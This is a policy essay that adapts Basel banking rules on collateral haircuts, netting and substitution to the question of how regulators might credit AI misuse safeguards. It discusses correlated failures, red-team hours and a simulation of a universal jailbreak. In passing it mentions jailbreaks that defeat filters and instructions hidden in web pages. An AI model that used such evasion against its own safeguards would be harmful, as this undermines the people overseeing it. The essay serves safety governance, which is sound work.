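The Basel Committee does not accept resecuritisations as collateral. They can lose all their value if the estimates behind them are slightly wrong, and some claims about AI safeguards have the same weakness. A developer might put six safeguards on a model, estimate that each fails one time in ten, and multiply the rates to claim that all six fail together one time in a million. Like the buyers of resecuritisations, the developer would be assuming that the parts fail independently. A regulator could exclude any combined figure that rests on multiplication alone. A closed list of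 eligible safeguards would discourage new kinds, though, so the regulator would also need a way to admit them, such as a temporary discount that ends once the safeguard achieves a stated test record.

The Committee also rejects a borrower's own bonds as collateral, because they lose value when the borrower fails. A model that checks its own answers poses a similar problem, because the same flaw can lead it to write a harmful answer and then approve it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which examines software that AI systems write, defend and test, cites evidence that more capable models make more correlated errors. A model acting as a judge also favours models that resemble it. The problem may therefore be worst among the most capable models.

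A flat ban on using related models as checkers would go too far, however. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe a training method in which one AI system gives feedback on another's answers, and it has worked even when both came from the same starting model. A regulator could refuse credit for a related checker by default, but grant it if the developer shows that the checker catches as many harmful answers as an unrelated one. The testers should be independent too. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends separating the red team, who play the attacker, from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups do not share blind spots.

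### Relying on somebody else

Under substitution, the guaranteed part of a loan takes the guarantor's risk weight. An AI regulator could similarly replace a developer's test results with those of an independent auditor. This would remove the developer's conflict of interest, but an auditor makes a weaker promise than a guarantor, who must pay if the borrower defaults. An auditor who misjudges a filter may lose only its reputation.

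The auditor's incentives would therefore matter as much as a guarantor's capital does in banking. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies they examine. They also propose standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and those companies, and an oversight body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Until such arrangements exist, substitution should only replace the developer's figure with the auditor's, with the same discount for uncertainty.

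An insurer looks more like a guarantor because it promises money. But a bank loses only money when a loan fails, so a payment can fully compensate it. The victims of an engineered disease would be people outside the contract, and no payment would undo the harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) leaves risk transfer out of its definition of mitigation because it does not itself reduce harm. Insurance could still help indirectly if insurers inspected safeguards before selling cover. For now that cover is uncertain, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests about excluding AI risks.

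Netting would let a developer subtract a model's benefits from its harms. Companies already do this informally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework under which the developer considers risks and benefits when deciding how to release a model below the critical threshold. But banks may net only what the same two parties owe each other under an agreement that courts will enforce. A hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack has not agreed to offset that loss against a programmer's higher output.

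Subtracting a model's benefits from its harms is more defensible when both bear on the same harm, as when a model that helps attackers find software flaws also helps defenders fix them. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, suggest treating such defensive gains as a lower chance of a successful attack or less damage from one. The regulator should not subtract the gains in full, because attackers can use a flaw on the day they find it, while a hospital may need months to install the repair. The Basel formula for repos deals with a similar problem by keeping part of the gross exposure in the calculation.

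### How much to take off

A haircut table for AI might sort safeguards by type, by how recently outsiders tested them and by how long the testers needed to defeat them. Ziosi and colleagues group mitigations by whether they act on the training data, the model, the surrounding system or the wider world. Safety engineers generally prefer removing a hazard to guarding against it, and guarding against it to warning people about it. That suggests the smallest haircut for removing dangerous training data, a larger one for a filter and the largest for terms of use that forbid misuse.

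An order of preference does not give percentages, however, and government tests have shown that safeguards differ too much between developers for a haircut table with one row per type of safeguard. There is also no agreed quantity to discount. Published tests usually report how many dangerous requests a safeguard stops, but a filter that stops 90 out of 100 may prevent much less than 90% of the harm if the other ten answers are enough for the attacker. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that red-teaming can measure how hard a dangerous ability is to reach, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

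A floor needs less evidence. British testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined, so a regulator can safely assume that some risk remains with any of them. But Basel's 20% figure has no basis in AI, and a fixed floor at that level would give a filter that misses 15% of attacks the same credit as one that misses 1%. The regulator could lower the floor for safeguards that have survived long testing by outsiders, so that developers still have a reason to improve them.

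The 60% credit applies to a credit derivative that does not cover restructuring, a known gap whose importance is hard to estimate. AI safeguards also have known gaps. For example, a filter may read what customers type but miss instructions hidden in a web page that the model visits. Partial credit can be roughly right for accidental harm, because the share that passes through the gap may stay stable. But attackers will learn where the gap is and send everything through it, so a safeguard that covers 60% of today's attacks might stop almost none of next month's. It should get no credit against deliberate misuse until the developer closes the gap.

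The rule that doubles a bank's holding period after long margin disputes is easier to adapt, because it relies on recent conduct and needs no price history. The AI equivalent of the holding period is the time a developer takes to notice a broken safeguard and repair it or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues assume one month, which they call arbitrary. They simulated what happens when a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on any request, suddenly appears. In their example, risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, because amateur attackers need prolonged help to cause large-scale harm.

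If a developer missed its repair deadline more than twice in six months, a regulator could double the repair time it assumes. For a developer with a one-month deadline, the regulator would then assume two months, which is still within the three months. For one that had promised repairs in two months, it would assume four, and the developer would have to restrict access or show that its model posed less risk. Existing duties to report serious incidents would supply part of the record. The rule should count late repairs rather than jailbreaks found, because counting jailbreaks would give companies a reason to stop paying outsiders to report them. The regulator should also set the deadline, because the Basel rule is weakened by letting the bank's own estimate decide which disputes count.

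### An illustrative calculation

The maturity formula reduces the credit given for protection that ends before the loan does. For AI, the loan's remaining life becomes how long the model will be available, and the protection's life becomes how long the developer promises to keep testing the safeguard and to repair it or restrict access if it weakens.

All the inputs in this example are invented. Tests show that a safeguard cuts a harm by 90%, the regulator applies a 30% haircut, and the developer guarantees the safeguard for one year on a model available for three:

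credited cut = measured cut × (1 − haircut) × (t − 0.25) / (T − 0.25)

credited cut = 90% × (1 − 30%) × (1 − 0.25) / (3 − 0.25) = 63% × 0.27 = 17%

Here t is the length of the guarantee and T is the time the model will be available, both in years. A cut of 63% for one year out of three would average 21%, slightly more than the formula gives. The next table changes one input at a time:

| Change to the example | Credited cut | Harm assumed to remain |
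|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 83% |
| No haircut | 25% | 75% |
| 50% haircut | 12% | 88% |
| Tests show a 99% cut | 19% | 81% |
| Two-year guarantee | 40% | 60% |
| Three-year guarantee | 63% | 37% |
| Developer withdraws the model after one year | 63% | 37% |
| Six-month guarantee | 0% | 100% |
| Model available for five years or more | 10% | 90% |

The credit depends far more on the length of the guarantee than on the quality of the safeguard. Improving the measured cut in harm from 90% to 99% lets through a tenth as much harm but raises the credit by less than two percentage points, while a second year of guarantee adds 23 points. The developer can also reach 63% by promising to withdraw the model when the guarantee ends. This is a useful incentive, but only a developer that hosts its model can keep the promise, because nobody can recall downloaded weights.

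Basel's periods are too long for AI. A safeguard guaranteed for six months gets no credit because Basel sets a one-year minimum for protection that expires before the exposure does. Audit findings on AI systems can go out of date in days or weeks, so almost no current evidence would support a one-year guarantee. If the regulator dropped the one-year minimum and replaced the three-month cut-off with one week, a three-month guarantee on a model available for a year would earn a 15% cut, compared with zero under the Basel periods.

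The result would matter most where obligations come in tiers. Suppose a model scores 100 without safeguards, a score above 75 brings the strictest duties, and a score below 40 brings the lightest. The example model scores 83, which puts it in the strictest tier. With a two-year guarantee it scores 60 and is in the middle tier, and with a three-year guarantee it scores 37 and is in the lightest. If the regulator then raised the haircut from 30% to 35%, the score would be 41.5 and the model would return to the middle tier. A small change in the haircut, which nobody can estimate well, would therefore change the developer's legal duties.

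Such tiers would have to cover duties that depend on safeguards, like how often outside tests take place or which customers get full access. They could not replace the European Union's classification of models, which does not take safeguards into account.

Another defect of the calculation is that a 30% haircut caps the credit at 70%, even for a perfect safeguard. A borrower can overcome a haircut by pledging more collateral than it owes, but a safeguard cannot cut a harm by more than 100%. Anterola and colleagues show why the cap matters. They estimate the expected harm from each kind of cyber attack as attempts per year times the chance of success times the damage per success, then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. For a model able to complete a whole simulated network intrusion, their central figures imply that public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year.

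To bring this below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce effective exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access. A safeguard with a 30% haircut could never get credit for a reduction that large. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves and present the 1.5% as a target for audits. Those audits would need data on how often identity checks accept the wrong people, how often users evade monitoring, and how well the company protects its weights.

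A better design might multiply the measured failure rate by a fixed factor. If the regulator tripled it, a safeguard that missed 10% of the harm in testing would count as missing 30%, and one that missed 1% would count as missing 3%. The factor of three is as arbitrary as the 30% haircut, but better safeguards would still earn substantially more credit.

### Red-team hours as a haircut

The most developed proposal for borrowing from Basel came in July 2026. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes an early-warning system for models that developers use internally, with requirements that tighten as the measured risk grows. One of its three measures is effective compute-at-risk (ECAR), which estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

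ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used in training. A rates the model's autonomy from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous models, and R rates its reach into other systems on the same scale, relative to the most widely used models. Because the formula multiplies these factors, a powerful model isolated from other systems would score close to zero. Mehta therefore sets a small minimum for R above a certain level of capability, which serves the same purpose as Basel's 20% floor.

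The comparison with haircuts concerns cumulative red-team hours (CRTH):

CRTH = sum of (h × ι × α)

For each group of testers, h is the hours worked, ι is a weight for independence and α is a weight for access to the model. Mehta says this works much like a volatility haircut, because a model with few weighted hours is more uncertain and must face stricter controls. The remaining measure, the alignment robustness score, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions.

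Mehta works through an invented model that about 400 researchers use inside one company. These are its red-team hours:

| Testers | Hours worked | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team, with full access | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor, able to retrain the model | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National safety institute, with hosted access only | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
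| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The illustrative minimum for a model in the top risk tier is 1,000 weighted hours, so this one has had too little testing. It is in the top tier only because Mehta uses the upper ends of the ranges for both autonomy and reach, which together double ECAR. The autonomy range is wide because the company disclosed only some of the tools the model can use. The robustness score of 0.62 is also below the minimum of 0.75. The company would have to isolate the model from most of its network, stop it from writing to the company's software pipeline until an independent audit, freeze the number of users and tools, and commission an independent evaluation.

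The weights would give the company a good reason to open its model to outsiders. The company is 412 weighted hours short. Closing the gap would take its own team another 1,373 hours. It would take the national institute 1,030 hours with its present access, or 412 with full access.

The comparison with haircuts is loose, however. A Basel haircut reduces the value of an asset, while the weighted hours only have to reach a minimum. The hours also measure effort rather than results, so a team that finds forty weaknesses in 500 hours earns the same score as one that finds none, and Mehta acknowledges that a heavily tested model is not always safer. The proposal therefore depends on the robustness score to reflect what the testers found. The hours would be more useful as a guide to how far to trust a measured failure rate, since a low rate after 2,000 hours is better evidence than the same rate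 after 20.

Mehta considers gaming the most important structural problem and draws the remedies from Basel's experience with banks' internal models. Regulators would publish standard tables for rating autonomy and reach, which any trained assessor should apply in the same way. The tables would work like Basel's output floor, which limits what banks can gain from using their own models. Companies would disclose both their own ECAR and the standard one, so that outsiders could see any difference. Auditors could check the ratings, with penalties for serious misreporting. Controls would be based on averages over a period, so companies would gain less from looking good on a single date.

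These remedies suit ECAR better than they suit red-team hours. A company could add hours by repeating old attacks. Mehta wants to discount duplicated work, but identifying it would require an expert who knows the earlier tests well.

Mehta also describes where the comparison with banking fails. Capability does not appear on a balance sheet that an accountant can check, and no market continually reprices an AI company's risk. AI develops over weeks and quarters, faster than credit cycles, so supervisors have less time to think. Central banks can lend to banks in a crisis, but nobody can provide a similar rescue once a harmful AI system has spread.

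The American agencies that would run the scheme have no power to demand the reports, so Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot. He accepts that critics could call the measures "estimates layered on estimates" that provide false assurance. He replies that he borrows Basel's functions, not its form, and that pilot exercises should test the measures before anyone relies on them. That is a fair answer for a research programme, and it means that minimums like the 1,000 hours should not trigger controls until the pilots have shown that they separate safer models from more dangerous ones.

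### Objections to the banking analogy

Haircuts on shares are based on decades of daily prices, a kind of record that AI safeguards lack. But the Basel Committee has also chosen discounts without such a record. Its 40% haircut on unpaid invoices, its 60% recognition of credit derivatives with incomplete cover and the 15% it once proposed for legal risk are all round figures that rest largely on judgement. A regulator could set discounts for AI safeguards in the same way, and a rough discount would probably be better than accepting developers' figures in full.

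A bank can be wrong about many invoices and still survive, because the errors partly cancel out across thousands of borrowers. There are only a few leading AI models, so errors about their safeguards have less room to cancel out. *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods* (2025) makes a related criticism. It contrasts autonomous AI with banking, where imperfect rules need not close every bank, and doubts that Basel's arithmetic could deal with losses such as the $6 billion that Société Générale lost to fraudulent trading. Haircuts on collateral were never meant to cover fraud, but the contrast with banking is sound.

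Repeated measurement could eventually replace the missing prices. Clymer and colleagues would pay red-teamers to attack a safeguard continuously and record how many harmful requests each gets answered over time. The developer would then estimate how far the extra time needed to get past the safeguards would deter real attackers. If a plan takes 10 weeks with an unprotected model and getting past the safeguards adds 15, only people willing to spend 25 weeks remain a danger. The expected annual harm is the number of attempts a year, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success given how long attackers will persist. Clymer and colleagues describe this as a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and warn that an overcautious version would raise false alarms. Still, it would produce a dated series of results that a regulator could compare with later incidents, which no haircut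 table for AI could do today.

Attackers also adapt. Basel's square-root rule assumes that losses build up from many small, independent price moves, whereas one published jailbreak can make a strong filter useless in an afternoon. No percentage discount based on past tests would cover that. It is better to assume that the safeguard fails completely and ask whether the developer could restrict access before serious harm followed, as in the three-month simulation. This test works only for harms that take attackers weeks or months to cause. Clymer and colleagues leave faster harms as an open problem, and for those a regulator should give no credit to safeguards that the developer must repair after each attack.

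Safeguards may also fail together. In Dung and Mai's example, ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one in ten billion cases if they were independent, and in 10% of cases if they shared every weakness. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended with seven ways such techniques can fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the failures are shared. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out monitoring and other measures that work after training, so filters may share fewer weaknesses.

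A cautious regulator could credit only the strongest safeguard, much as the Basel Committee gives no credit for the fact that a borrower and guarantor are unlikely to both default. That would leave developers no reward for adding a second layer, so the regulator should allow more credit when testers have attacked both layers at once and measured how often both fail. Dung and Mai argue that a less reliable technique can be worth more than a better one if it fails under different conditions. Joint tests would reveal such cases. To catch weaknesses shared between companies, Mehta's coordinating agency would raise an alert when the same type of jailbreak worked at two or more developers.

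False precision is the hardest objection to answer. A credited cut of 17% looks like a measurement, although every input in the example is invented. Anterola and colleagues reduce the problem by basing their lowest cyber threshold on whether a model can complete a 32-step simulated attack from start to finish. This yes-or-no threshold would stand even if their dollar estimates proved wrong. They also want testers to fix the number of attempts and the computing budget in advance, because two successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, and success rates rise with the budget. Setting the same limits would help when testing safeguards, because a failure rate means little unless the testers report how long they tried.

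Even an accurate percentage would not be enough to judge safeguards against the worst harms. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that multiplying probability by severity breaks down when the severity is close to unlimited, because the smallest chance of an existential catastrophe then outweighs everything else. British safety regulation handles this by requiring companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that rule, a developer with a 90% effective filter would still have to add a second safeguard if it were reasonably practicable, however much credit the first had received. Discounted figures could reasonably decide how often outsiders test a model, where a mistake would mean some wasted or missing tests, but the decision to release a model that could help kill thousands of people should not depend on them.
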